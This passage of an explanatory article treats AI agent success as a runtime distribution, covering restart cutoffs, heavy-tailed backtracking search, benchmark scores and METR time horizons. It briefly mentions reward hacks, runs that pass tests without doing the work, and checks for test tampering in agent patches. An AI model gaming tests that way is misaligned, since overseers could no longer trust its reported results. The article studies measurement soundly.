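# Modeling AI Agent Task Success as a Runtime Distribution with Restarts

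## What does it mean to give an agent's success a runtime distribution?

A runtime distribution gives the probability that a randomised procedure will solve one fixed problem within any given amount of work. Computer scientists have plotted these distributions for search algorithms since the 1990s. AI agents also make random choices, so an agent working on a task has a runtime distribution too. Its shape affects how much a solved task costs and whether more tries would help.

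Suppose an agent tries to fix the same software bug many times, each time starting with a fresh copy of the faulty code. In some runs it finds a working fix after 5 calls to its language model, in others after 25, and in others never. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) reports something close to this on real bugs in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. On one bug, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found a fix in four runs out of five, after 5 to 9 calls. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent also fixed that bug in four runs out of five, but after 21 to 27 calls. On a different bug, all five DeepSeek runs succeeded, after 13 to 28 calls. The code and the instructions stayed the same from run to run. Runs with the same model still varied because language models draw each next piece of text at random from the likely ones, and a different early draw can change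 the rest of the run.

An agent is a language model working in a loop. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada, 2026) breaks the loop into three stages: software observes the environment and puts the observations into a request, the model reasons about the next action, and the software executes that action and waits for new observations. Each request to the model is a model call. A token is the smallest unit of text the model processes, usually a word or part of one, and a call may involve a hundred tokens or many thousands. An attempt is one run of an agent on one task, starting from the task's original state. The verifier is whatever decides whether an answer is correct. For the SymPy bugs, it was a hidden set of tests that the original code fails and a known correct fix passes.

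### Las Vegas and Monte Carlo algorithms

In a Las Vegas algorithm, chance affects only the running time. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 2013; first presented in 1998) requires that any solution the algorithm returns be correct and that its running time on a given problem be a random variable. A Monte Carlo algorithm has a bounded running time but may return a wrong answer, usually with a small probability. According to the entry *Las Vegas algorithm* in the Dictionary of Algorithms and Data Structures, a Monte Carlo algorithm also gets more precise the longer it runs. Some definitions also require a Las Vegas algorithm to finish in finite time on average. Hoos and Stützle's definition does not, which suits agents because some attempts never succeed.

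An agent without a verifier resembles a Monte Carlo algorithm, because it stops when the model ends the run, and the answer may be wrong. With a reliable verifier, the agent can be rerun until an answer passes, so the user receives only correct answers and chance affects only how long they wait. The problem set *Randomness and geometry in the design of algorithms* includes this conversion as a standard exercise, taken from Motwani and Raghavan's textbook. If a run takes $R$ on average, a check takes $V$, and a run is correct with probability $\gamma$, then the expected total is at most $(R+V)/\gamma$, because each round takes $R+V$ and the first success takes $1/\gamma$ rounds on average. For example, an agent that uses 100,000 tokens per run and succeeds a quarter of the time needs 400,000 tokens on average if checking uses none. The formula assumes that $\gamma$ is the same in every round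 and above zero, since the loop never ends if the agent cannot solve the task.

How far this applies depends on the verifier. Jain and Vedam inspected every successful patch for tampering with the tests and found none, but they acknowledge that a finite set of tests does not cover every aspect of a correct repair. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a similar check. Reviewers look for "reward hacks", runs that obtain the score without doing the work as intended, and rescore runs where necessary. An agent checked by a weak test suite is a Las Vegas algorithm only for passing the tests. It remains a Monte Carlo algorithm for fixing the bug, because a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong.

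### Ten runs on one bug

The runtime $T$ is the amount of work an attempt takes to first reach a verified solution, and it is infinite if the attempt never reaches one. Jain and Vedam ran hidden tests after every action, without the agent seeing them, so their $T$ is the point when a correct fix first existed, even if the agent later broke it. A benchmark that grades only the final submission would count the broken fix as a failure, so the two grading methods can produce different curves from the same runs.

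Work can mean tokens, model calls, dollars or minutes. Hoos and Stützle prefer counting operations to timing them, since a count does not depend on the machine. The same advice applies to agents. METR does not report agents' wall-clock time because it varies too much with the model provider and the exact setup.

Here are ten invented attempts on one bug, with a cap of 30 model calls.

| Run | Calls used | How the run ended | Runtime $T$ |
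|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | solved | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | solved | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | solved | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | agent submitted a wrong answer | infinite |
| 5 | 9 | solved | 9 |
| 6 | 14 | agent gave up | infinite |
| 7 | 16 | solved | 16 |
| 8 | 25 | solved | 25 |
| 9 | 30 | cap stopped the run | more than 30 |
| 10 | 30 | cap stopped the run | more than 30 |

The runtime distribution is $F(t) = P(T \le t)$, the probability that one attempt on this task has solved it by work $t$. The estimate is the number of runs solved by $t$ divided by all ten runs, which gives $F(5)=0.2$, $F(10)=0.4$, $F(20)=0.5$ and $F(30)=0.6$. The failures have to stay in the denominator. The six solved runs took 11 calls on average, but that average leaves out the four runs that failed. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* notes in its section *Evaluating Randomized Algorithms* that if only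 successful runs counted, the best algorithm would make a single random guess and stop.

A cutoff $c$ is the amount of work after which someone stops an unfinished attempt. The experimenter chose the cap of 30 beforehand as a cutoff, and the table also shows the result for any lower cutoff. With $c=10$, four of the ten attempts would have succeeded. The table doesn't show how many would have succeeded with $c=40$, because unfinished attempts were stopped at 30.

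The solving hazard is the chance of solving in the next unit of work, given that the attempt has not yet solved the task:

$$\lambda_u = P(T = u \mid T \ge u).$$

Four of the ten runs solved the bug in the first block of ten calls (0.40), one of the six unsolved runs did so in the second (0.17), and one of the five still unsolved did so in the third (0.20). Multiplying the chances of not solving in each block and subtracting the result from 1 gives the curve's value after 30 calls: $1 - 0.6 \times \tfrac{5}{6} \times \tfrac{4}{5} = 0.6$. Someone watching a live run would count only the runs still going at the start of each block, which excludes runs 4 and 6 once they have ended, and would get 0.40, 0.20 and 0.33. The last two figures rest on a single success each, so the rise at the end means very little.

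If the hazard is constant, runtimes follow an exponential distribution, and the time a run has already taken doesn't affect its chance of succeeding soon. Hoos and Stützle found this distribution for a well-tuned search algorithm on a hard logic problem. If the hazard falls over time, an old run is less likely to succeed soon than a new one. If it keeps falling towards zero, the distribution can have a heavy tail, with more very long runs than in any exponential distribution.

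### Runs that end themselves

The four failed runs in the table are of two kinds. Runs 9 and 10 are censored, meaning that the cap stopped them and we know only that $T$ exceeds 30. Either might have solved the bug at call 31. Runs 4 and 6 ended on their own, so we know that those attempts will never solve it.

Suppose an analyst also treats runs 4 and 6 as censored and applies the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard tool for censored data. This method treats a run censored at call 8 as having had the same chance of later success as the runs still going. The resulting estimate of $F(30)$ is 0.71, which is 11 percentage points above the actual fraction of 0.60 because it describes a hypothetical agent that never gives up and never submits a wrong answer.

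Self-ended runs also leave part of their budget unused. Run 4 used 8 of its 30 calls, and the other 22 could go to a new attempt. The ten runs in the table used 148 calls in total, or about 25 per solved run. If all four failures had used the full 30 calls, the total would be 186, or 31 per solved run.

Jain and Vedam therefore label every run as verified, ended by a protocol failure, or censored. Their software shuts a run down after three consecutive invalid replies from the model. This counts as giving up, because the cause lies in the run itself. When they gave Luna 60 calls on four hard bugs, one of 20 attempts succeeded, 17 ended in such a shutdown, and two reached the cap. A reader who saw only the total of 19 failures would think that more time might have helped all 19 runs.

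Because some attempts have an infinite runtime, $F$ may level off below 1. In the invented data, two of the ten runs have infinite runtime, so no cap could raise the fraction of successes above 0.8. The final level is between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on whether the two censored runs would eventually have succeeded. Hoos and Stützle call an algorithm "essentially incomplete" if its curve stays below 1 on some solvable problem, and show one whose curve levels off at about 0.09. An agent that can submit a wrong answer and stop is essentially incomplete in the same sense.

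### One benchmark score is one point on the curve

A benchmark reports the percentage of attempts that succeed within a fixed cutoff $c$. For a single task, that percentage estimates $F(c)$. Over many tasks, it estimates the average of $F(c)$ across tasks, which is one point on the pooled success curve. This curve shows the share of attempts across all tasks that have succeeded by each budget.

The choice of $c$ can matter a great deal. Jain and Vedam ran both models five times on each of seven bugs. Within 30 calls, Luna solved 29 of 35 attempts (83%) and DeepSeek solved 24 (69%). With a limit of 16 calls, Luna's score would have been the same, because its slowest success took 16 calls. DeepSeek's would have dropped to 23% at most, because 27 of its attempts were still running unsolved. The gap between them would have grown from 14 points to at least 60. Curves can also cross, as in the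 textbook's comparison of search methods on a scheduling puzzle, where one method is ahead up to 60 steps and behind afterwards.

Reporting the average runtime does not solve the problem. Hoos and Stützle consider an algorithm whose runtime has a mean and standard deviation that are both 100 seconds, and ask how long it must run to have a 99% chance of success. The best guarantee from the mean alone is 10,000 seconds. Using the standard deviation as well lowers the guarantee to 1,100 seconds. If the distribution is known to be exponential, the answer is 460 seconds.

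The usual score for repeated tries is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For one task and independent attempts,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - F(c))^k.$$

The formula applies the same cutoff to all $k$ attempts, though the name pass@k doesn't include it. In the ten-run example, pass@3 is 0.78 with a cutoff of 10 calls, which takes at most 30 calls in total, and 0.94 with a cutoff of 30, which takes up to 90. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) argues more generally that pass@k, the stricter pass^k (all $k$ attempts succeed) and the success rate by number of steps can all be derived from one distribution of success times. The paper models an agent as moving at random between a few states until it reaches success or failure, and its fitted curves stayed within 0.053 of held-out data. Those data came from controlled test sets, and the method has not yet been tested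 on raw runs from a benchmark such as SWE-bench, the collection of software bugs that includes the SymPy ones.

The formula also holds only within one task, so applying it to an average across tasks can overstate how much retries help. METR runs each task six times. It reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance per attempt on each mixed task, so that its average across all the tasks is also 50%. Putting 0.5 into the formula gives a pass@6 of 98%, but computing it task by task gives 66%, because retries did nothing for the third that always failed. Six failures don't prove that a task is impossible, since an agent with a 10% chance per attempt fails six times in a row more than half the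 time.

For this reason, Hoos and Stützle insist on measuring one problem at a time. They ran a search algorithm on 100 random logic formulas of the same size. The curves for individual formulas were roughly exponential, so no moment was better than any other for restarting. The average of the 100 curves seemed to have a best restart point at around 750 steps, but only because it mixed easy formulas with hard ones.

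There is little agent data for estimating runtime distributions. The textbook recommends about 100 runs on a problem for a rough curve and 1,000 for a reasonably accurate one. Jain and Vedam had five runs per bug and model, so each single-task curve can rise only in steps of 0.2.

### The agent's work and the human's time

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, also plots success against time, but it uses the time a human takes to do the task. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, define the measure formally. Let $p(h)$ be an agent's average success probability on tasks that take a human time $h$. The 50% time horizon is the $h$ at which $p(h)$ falls to one half. For the GPT-5 agent it was about 2 hours 17 minutes, which doesn't measure how long the agent worked.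 METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, and Nguyen and Fithian state that they ignore the time AIs take. Confusingly, they use $T$ for the human's time.

On the agent's clock the task stays fixed, the work grows and $F(t)$ rises. On the human clock the agent's allowance stays fixed, the tasks get longer and $p(h)$ falls. The two are connected by

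$$p(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[F_{\text{task}}(c) \mid \text{human time} = h\right],$$

where $c$ is the limit on the agent's tokens and time. A time horizon therefore has a cutoff inside it, and a more generous limit could lengthen the horizon of an unchanged model. The chance of going fatally wrong in the next minute of human-equivalent task length, the failure hazard, belongs to the human clock and is a different quantity from the solving hazard.

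Human time does not convert to agent time at a fixed rate. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes, then rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still scores difficulty by how long human testers took and adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

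Human completion times can be censored too. A professional who fails after five hours has shown that the task takes them more than five hours, much like a run that hits its cap. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its method, explains that it excluded failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and that treating those attempts as censored would increase the measured task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for failed attempts and got time horizons 28% to 47% longer, but the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variant.

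The relevant part of $F$ depends on how it will be used. A company that pays for solved tasks also pays for failed attempts, so its cost per solve depends on how often attempts succeed and how much the failed ones consume before they end. Someone assessing the threat from an attacker who can run an agent repeatedly against one target needs the probability of at least one success within the attacker's whole budget, which can be far higher than the score from a single capped attempt. Comparing two agents requires a common budget, because an agent given ten short tries and one given a single long try are measured at different points on their curves.

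## Why do search algorithms get stuck, and why does restarting them help?

A restart throws away the work a run has done, so it helps only if the solving hazard falls as the run gets older. Hoos and Stützle saw no such fall on the individual logic formulas they tested. In the late 1990s, Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and their co-authors found a very steep decline in backtracking search, a different family of algorithms.

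### One bad choice in a small timetable

Backtracking search builds a solution one choice at a time and undoes its latest choice when it reaches a dead end. Suppose a conference has to schedule twelve talks, each in the morning or the afternoon. The speaker of talk B leaves at noon, so B must be in the morning. Talks A and B cannot be in the same half of the day. The other ten talks can go in either half.

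Suppose the solver places A first and B last, and begins by putting A in the morning. It places the ten unconstrained talks and then has no legal slot for B. It goes back to its latest choice, moves the tenth talk to the other half of the day and tries B again, which fails for the same reason. The solver works through all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ arrangements of the ten talks before it returns to the mistake, which was putting A in the morning. With twenty unconstrained talks, there would be more than a million arrangements.

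If the solver had put A in the afternoon, it would have needed at most 13 placements. So if a coin toss decides where A goes first, half of all runs finish within 13 placements and the other half take over a thousand. If we instead stop each unfinished run after 20 placements and start again with a new toss, the solver needs two runs on average, so the expected total is below 40 placements.

A real solver would avoid this trap because it checks, after each choice, which options remain for the other variables. But these checks miss conflicts that involve many variables at once, and those conflicts trap the solver in the same way on a much larger scale.

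### Ten thousand runs on the same problem

Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997), in *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, reported what they believed were the first heavy-tailed distributions in a purely computational setting. Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) gave the fullest account three years later, in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. Their test problems included completing a Latin square (a grid in which every symbol must appear exactly once in each row and column), making school timetables and sports schedules, planning how to move packages by truck and plane, assigning a program's variables to a processor's registers, and designing a small adding circuit. They wrote many of these as satisfiability (SAT) problems, in which the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true.

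The solvers were originally deterministic. At each step, a solver scored the possible next choices with a rule of thumb and broke ties in a fixed order. Gomes and colleagues broke the ties at random instead. Where the rule seldom produced ties, they treated every choice within a set percentage of the best score as tied. They then ran a solver on one problem, usually 10,000 times, changing only the random seed, and counted the backtracks in each run.

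On a Latin square with 11 rows and 30% of its cells filled in, half the search runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000. On a school timetable, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not found a solution after a million. As more runs were added for the Latin square, the median stayed at one backtrack, but the average kept shifting because of occasional extreme runs.

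Researchers had seen extreme runtimes before, when they ran a deterministic solver over large collections of similar problems. *How much backtracking does it take to color random graphs?* recounts that they first took this to mean many of the problems were exceptionally hard. But when the solver broke ties randomly, some runs solved those same problems quickly, so the difficulty lay partly in the combination of a problem with one particular sequence of choices. At least some of the variation that had looked like differences in difficulty between tasks was chance variation between runs on the same task, which restarts can exploit.

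### Tails with no average

A runtime distribution has a power-law tail if, for large $t$,

$$P(T > t) \approx C\,t^{-\alpha}.$$

The left side is the survival function, $1 - F(t)$. Taking logarithms gives $\log P(T>t) \approx \log C - \alpha \log t$, so the tail is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ on a plot with two logarithmic axes. An exponential tail on the same plot curves downwards more and more steeply. Gomes and colleagues found nearly straight tails for the Latin squares, the timetable, the logistics plan and the register problem.

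The mean of a runtime is the area under its survival function. For a power law, that area is finite only if $\alpha > 1$, and the variance is finite only if $\alpha > 2$. Here are their estimates of $\alpha$.

| Problem | Estimated $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Latin square, 11 rows, 30% filled | 0.47 |
| Latin square, 15 rows, 30% filled | 0.32 |
| Latin square, 15 rows, 40% filled | 0.15 |
| Latin square, 30 rows, 55% filled | 0.39 |
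| School timetable | 0.22 |
| Logistics plan, Satz solver | 0.36 |
| Logistics plan, Relsat solver | 0.67 |
| Register allocation | 0.10 |

Every value is below 1, so every fitted distribution has an infinite mean, which would explain why the average never settled. The estimates come from roughly the longest 30% of runs, with an adjustment for runs that hit the cap, usually a million backtracks. The true mean is finite, because a backtracking solver eventually exhausts its search tree. Gomes and colleagues accept this but note that the trees are too large for any practical run to reach the end. The infinite mean is a property of the fitted curve, which is a good description only over the range they could observe.

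The conference example shows how a power law can arise. Suppose there are very many unconstrained talks, and that after misplacing A the solver picks B next with probability 0.3 at every step. Each extra talk placed before B makes the trap 0.7 times as likely and twice as large. The trap is at least $n$ talks deep with probability $0.7^n$, and searching a trap of depth $n$ takes about $2^n$ steps, so the chance of a search longer than $t$ steps is about $0.7^{\log_2 t} = t^{-0.51}$. The mean diverges because each extra level adds $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$ times as much to the average as the level before it.

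Gomes, Fernández and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions*, proved in general that if the probability of a fruitless subtree of depth $N$ falls as $e^{-bN}$, and searching it takes $k^N$ steps, then the runtime tail is at least as heavy as a power law with $\alpha = b/\ln k$. They measured $b$ and $k$ on small random problems, with no cap on the runs. The formula gave estimates of $\alpha$ close to those from the runtimes, at 0.26 compared with 0.27 for one problem and 0.439 compared with 0.443 for another.

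In the same experiments, heavy tails disappeared as the researchers added constraints. There were no more short runs, every run became similarly long, and the tail began to fall exponentially. On problems with 17 variables, this happened when roughly 9% of the value pairs were forbidden. A hard problem therefore doesn't necessarily have a heavy tail, and restarting helps little if all the runs are long.

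### What restarts gained

Suppose a solver restarts after every $c$ backtracks. For the total work $S$ to exceed $s$, at least $\lfloor s/c \rfloor$ independent runs must have failed, so

$$P(S > s) \le (1 - F(c))^{\lfloor s/c \rfloor}.$$

With restarts at a fixed cutoff, the probability that a search is still unsolved falls exponentially with the number of runs, whatever the tail of the single-run runtime distribution looks like. On the logistics problem, 0.9% of runs succeeded within 16 backtracks, so after 5,000 backtracks, or 312 runs, about $0.991^{312} \approx 6\%$ of searches should still be unsolved. Gomes and colleagues observed around 5%. Without restarts, around 70% were still unsolved after 100,000 backtracks.

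Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998), in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, compared the original deterministic solvers with randomised versions that restarted.

| Problem | Deterministic solver | With random restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics plan | 108 minutes | 95 seconds |
| Adding circuit, 32 gates | over 24 hours | 165 seconds |
| Adding circuit, 31 gates | over 24 hours | 17 minutes |
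| Sports schedule, 14 teams | 411 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Sports schedule, 16 teams | over 24 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Sports schedule, 18 teams | over 48 hours | about 22 hours |
| Stacking blocks | 30 minutes | 23 minutes |

Most randomised runs of the logistics problem without restarts also took over an hour, so the result was not due to one unlucky deterministic run. The table still makes restarts look better than they were, because its times leave out the trial and error the researchers used to find near-optimal cutoffs. The 18-team figure also seems to rest on a single solution, found after 20 tries of about an hour each. In the block-stacking problem, the researchers found no heavy tail, and restarts helped little.

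Avoiding very long runs was only part of the benefit. Solving the logistics problem took an average of 307,550 backtracks with a cutoff of 128,000, and 1,861 with a cutoff of 16. Over 99% of the short runs failed, but each used at most 16 backtracks, so the average total stayed low. A cutoff of 4 was too low and raised the average to 147,816. The next section explains how to calculate the best cutoff from the runtime distribution.

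Restarts can help even when quick runs are extremely rare. *Restart method and exponential acceleration of random 3-SAT instances resolutions* analyses random formulas on which the chance of a quick run shrinks exponentially with problem size. Restarts still save time if the time for an ordinary run grows faster than that chance shrinks. Without restarts, the solver took about a day on formulas with 500 variables, but with them it solved formulas with 1,000 variables in 15 minutes.

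### Backdoors

*Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (Williams, Gomes and Selman, 2003) proposed an explanation for why some runs are quick even on problems with thousands of variables. Solvers contain a fast simplification procedure that can finish easy problems on its own. A backdoor is a set of variables for which some choice of values leaves a problem that this procedure can finish. In the conference example, talk A is a backdoor because once it is scheduled in the afternoon, the rest is easy.

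Williams and colleagues ran a randomised solver on practical problems and recorded the fewest variables it had to set before simplification could solve the rest of the problem. The number was 12 out of 6,783 for the logistics problem, 53 out of 8,704 for the 32-gate adding circuit, and 14 out of 1,235 for a Latin square. These are the smallest backdoors the solver found, so smaller ones may exist.

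The twelve backdoor variables have only 4,096 possible true-or-false settings, but the solver isn't given a list of which variables they are. Suppose its scoring rule picks a backdoor variable 80% of the time. The chance that its first twelve picks are all backdoor variables is then $0.8^{12} \approx 7\%$, so a solver that restarts needs about 15 runs on average to get one where they are. At up to 4,096 settings per run, that is about 60,000 calls to the simplifier, compared with $2^{6{,}783}$ possible settings of all the variables. A run that starts with the wrong variables may spend a very long time on settings that make no difference, which is why the same problem can have both very short and very long runs.

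Williams and colleagues proved that restarts solve such problems in polynomial time if the backdoor's size grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of variables and the scoring rule picks backdoor variables with at least some constant probability. They also proved that, with a small enough backdoor and the same kind of scoring rule, the runtimes of single runs have a tail at least as heavy as a power law. The assumption about the scoring rule is the weak point. They say that good rules exist in practice, but they measured the sizes of backdoors, not how often a solver picks backdoor variables.

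### Milder tails in local search

Local search starts with random values for all the variables and changes one at a time until the formula is true, so it has no tree to get trapped in. When Gomes and colleagues ran a local search solver on the logistics problem, the heavy tail disappeared.

More recent results fall between that one and a power law. Lorenz and Nickerl (2019), in *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT*, ran a local search solver 300 times on each of 1,632 solvable random formulas. They compared the runtimes with several standard distributions, including the Weibull, the lognormal and the exponential. The Weibull has survival function $e^{-(t/s)^k}$, and its hazard falls over time if $k<1$, stays constant if $k=1$ and rises if $k>1$. In the lognormal, the logarithm of the runtime follows a bell curve. The Weibull passed a goodness-of-fit test on 93.7% of the formulas, the lognormal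 on 78.0%, and the exponential, for which restarts are useless, on 52.3%. More than one distribution passed on many formulas, so the results don't show which one is correct.

Restarts helped much less here than in backtracking search. The best fixed cutoff for each formula gave an average speed-up of 1.39 times. This figure is probably too high, because Lorenz and Nickerl chose each cutoff and measured its benefit on the same 300 runs. When they calculated cutoffs from the fitted curves instead, the speed-up was at most 1.30 times. Curves that seem to fit well overall can still be wrong in the parts that determine a good cutoff.

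The theoretical case for restarts also doesn't depend on a power law. A distribution is long-tailed if, for any fixed extra time $y$, the chance that a run lasts beyond $t+y$, given that it has lasted beyond $t$, approaches 1 as $t$ grows. The lognormal has this property. Wörz and Lorenz (2021), in *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms*, proved that, under mild technical conditions, every long-tailed algorithm has a restart cutoff that lowers its expected runtime. Intuitively, the hazard falls towards zero, so the expected remaining time grows without limit and eventually exceeds the expected time of a fresh run.

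Their experiments support long tails in average runtime across versions of the same formula. They made 5,000 versions of each formula by adding clauses (conditions) that already followed from it, solved each version 100 times, and averaged the runtimes. For one solver, a test rejected the lognormal on only 5 of 230 formulas, fewer than chance alone would produce. Averaging removes most of the luck between runs on one version, so these distributions describe differences between versions. To exploit them, a restart would have to draw a new version as well as a new random seed.

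### When restarts hurt, and when they are not clean

Restarts make search perform worse on some problems. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) tested several scoring rules with and without restarts, and every rule performed worse with restarts on the Market Split Problem. The task in this problem is to divide customers between two sales teams so that the demand for every product is split in a given proportion. All the proportions must be right at once, so there may be few lucky early choices for a restart to find, in which case restarting would only throw away completed search.

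One of the scoring rules in that comparison also carried information about difficult constraints from one restart to the next. Modern SAT solvers do this on a much larger scale. When they reach a dead end, they identify the combination of choices that caused it and add a clause that forbids it. After a restart, they drop their current choices but keep many of the learned clauses. The runs are no longer independent draws from one distribution, so the formula for $P(S>s)$ does not apply. *Learning-Sensitive Backdoors with Restarts* shows that the size of the relevant backdoors depends on how the solver learns. The success of restarts in today's solvers is therefore weak evidence for clean restarts. These solvers' restarts are more like agent restarts that keep state, which a later section covers.

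### What the explanation requires

A clean restart needs random choices that are independent of those in earlier runs. A solver that always first tries putting talk A in the morning will get stuck in the same way after every restart.

For restarts to help, the problem must also have a solution that a run can reach before the cutoff. On the logistics problem, no run succeeded with a cutoff of two backtracks. A solver with a fixed cutoff may restart forever on an unsolvable problem, so Gomes and colleagues gradually raised the cutoff to let the solver prove that no solution existed. They also found no heavy tails on unsolvable problems.

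Restarting helps much less when each reset takes a lot of work. At a cutoff of 16, the logistics problem took about 110 runs per solution. If setting up each new run took as much work as 1,000 backtracks, the total would rise from 1,861 backtracks to the equivalent of about 113,000, and the advantage over a cutoff of 128,000 would shrink from 165-fold to less than threefold.

Finally, there must be a reliable verifier. For a timetable or a logical formula, a program can check a proposed solution against every constraint in a single pass.

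## How is the best moment to restart calculated?

Gomes and colleagues found good cutoffs by trial and error. Someone who knows a task's runtime distribution can instead calculate the best cutoff, because the distribution determines the expected total runtime, including restarts, for each cutoff.

### The cost of a cutoff

Suppose every unfinished attempt stops at cutoff $c$ and a new one begins from the original state. Let $\ell(c)$ be the expected total work until the first success. The first attempt uses $\min(T,c)$, which is its runtime if it succeeds in time and $c$ otherwise. With probability $1-F(c)$ it fails, and the expected work still to come is $\ell(c)$ again:

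$$\ell(c) = \mathbb{E}[\min(T,c)] + (1-F(c))\,\ell(c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ell(c) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(T,c)]}{F(c)}.$$

The numerator is the average work per attempt, and $1/F(c)$ is the average number of attempts. On the logistics problem, about 0.9% of runs succeeded within 16 backtracks, and nearly all the others used all 16. The formula therefore gives roughly $16/0.009 \approx 1{,}800$ backtracks, close to the 1,861 that Gomes and colleagues measured.

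Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, worked with runtimes in whole steps. Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues (2002), in *Dynamic Restart Policies*, give the formula for that case as

$$\ell(c) = \frac{c - \sum_{t<c} F(t)}{F(c)}.$$

The sum is the average work saved by attempts that succeed before the cutoff.

For example, 30% of attempts at a single task might solve it at 1M tokens and 20% at 20M tokens. The other 50% never solve it and run until someone stops them.

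| Cutoff | Average tokens per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1M | 0.3 | 3.3M |
| 20M | 14.3M | 0.5 | 28.6M |
| 50M | 29.3M | 0.5 | 58.6M |

The 20M cutoff has the higher success rate, so it would score higher on a benchmark, but each solve takes more than eight times as much runtime. Raising the cutoff from 20M to 50M adds no successes. Ashur and Har-Peled (2025) point out in *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* that when only certain solving times are possible, the best cutoff is always one of them.

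The same calculation works on recorded runs. For the ten invented runs in the first section, the average number of calls per success under a given cutoff is the total calls the runs would have used, divided by the number that would have succeeded. Runs 4 and 6 ended on their own after 8 and 14 calls, so they never add more than that to the total.

| Cutoff (calls) | Calls used by ten runs | Solved | Calls per solve | Calls per solve if each attempt needs 5 more to set up |
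|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 2 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 6 | 58 | 3 | 19.3 | 36.0 |
| 9 | 78 | 4 | 19.5 | 32.0 |
| 16 | 111 | 5 | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| 25 | 138 | 6 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| 30 | 148 | 6 | 24.7 | 33.0 |

The best cutoff is 6 calls if attempts need no set-up and 25 if each attempt needs five calls of set-up. With only ten runs, one more or one fewer success could change either cutoff.

### When the hazard has fallen far enough

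If the runtime distribution is smooth, we can find the best cutoff from the solving hazard. Raising the cutoff by a small amount $dc$ adds $(1-F(c))\,dc$ to the average work per attempt, because only unfinished attempts use the extra time. It adds $f(c)\,dc$ to the chance of success, where $f$ is the slope of $F$. The extra successes therefore cost

$$\frac{1-F(c)}{f(c)} = \frac{1}{\lambda(c)}$$

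each, where $\lambda(c)$ is the solving hazard. Raising the cutoff lowers the overall cost per solve if these extra successes cost less than $\ell(c)$, and raises it if they cost more. At the best cutoff $c^*$ the two are equal:

$$\lambda(c^*) = \frac{1}{\ell(c^*)}.$$

An attempt is worth continuing while its chance of solving the task in the next unit of work is higher than the restart policy's average number of solves per unit of work. If the best policy uses 4M tokens per solve, an attempt should stop when its chance of solving the task in the next 100,000 tokens drops below 2.5%. The hazard may be far below its peak by then. Wolter (2007), in *Stochastic Models for Restart, Rejuvenation and Checkpointing*, proves that the hazard equals the policy's average solve rate at the best cutoff. Wolter warns that the two are also equal at local minima and at maxima of the expected work per solve,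 so a cutoff that meets this condition still needs to be compared with others.

Restarting an agent usually has a fixed cost, such as preparing a fresh copy of the code and having the model read it again. If each attempt has a set-up cost $s$, the cost per solve is

$$\ell_s(c) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\min(T,c)] + s}{F(c)},$$

and the best cutoff satisfies $\lambda(c^*) = 1/\ell_s(c^*)$. Wolter charges $s$ for each restart but not for the first start, which lowers the total by $s$ and leaves the best cutoff unchanged. A higher set-up cost makes longer attempts more attractive. In the token example, $s$ would have to reach about 19M tokens before the 20M cutoff became cheaper than the 1M cutoff.

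### Why the cutoff stays the same

If the distribution for the task is known and attempts are independent, the same cutoff is best for every attempt. A failed attempt gives no new information about the next one, so there is no reason to allow more time after each failure. Choosing the cutoff at random doesn't help either. *First Passage Under Restart* (Pal and Reuveni, 2016) shows that the expected time with random cutoffs is a weighted average of $\ell(t)$ over the possible cutoffs $t$, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

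This argument fails when a failed attempt gives information about the task. Kautz and colleagues compare two situations. In the first, every attempt takes either 10 steps or 100, with equal probability. A cutoff of 10 then takes $10/0.5 = 20$ steps on average, compared with 55 without restarts. In the second, half of all tasks take 10 steps on every attempt and half take 100 on every attempt. The pooled success curve is the same in both situations, so the formula for $\ell(c)$ would again give a cutoff of 10. In the second situation, however, that cutoff would never solve half the tasks, and the best fixed policy is not to restart. The formula is therefore safe only when applied to the runtime distribution of a single task.

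### Which distributions reward a restart

Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, gives an exact test for whether any cutoff beats running without restarts. Let $Q(p)$ be the runtime within which a proportion $p$ of attempts succeed, and let $L(p)$ be the share of all work that goes into that fastest proportion. Economists use the same function, the Lorenz curve, to measure inequality of income. Restarts help if and only if, for some $p$ below 1,

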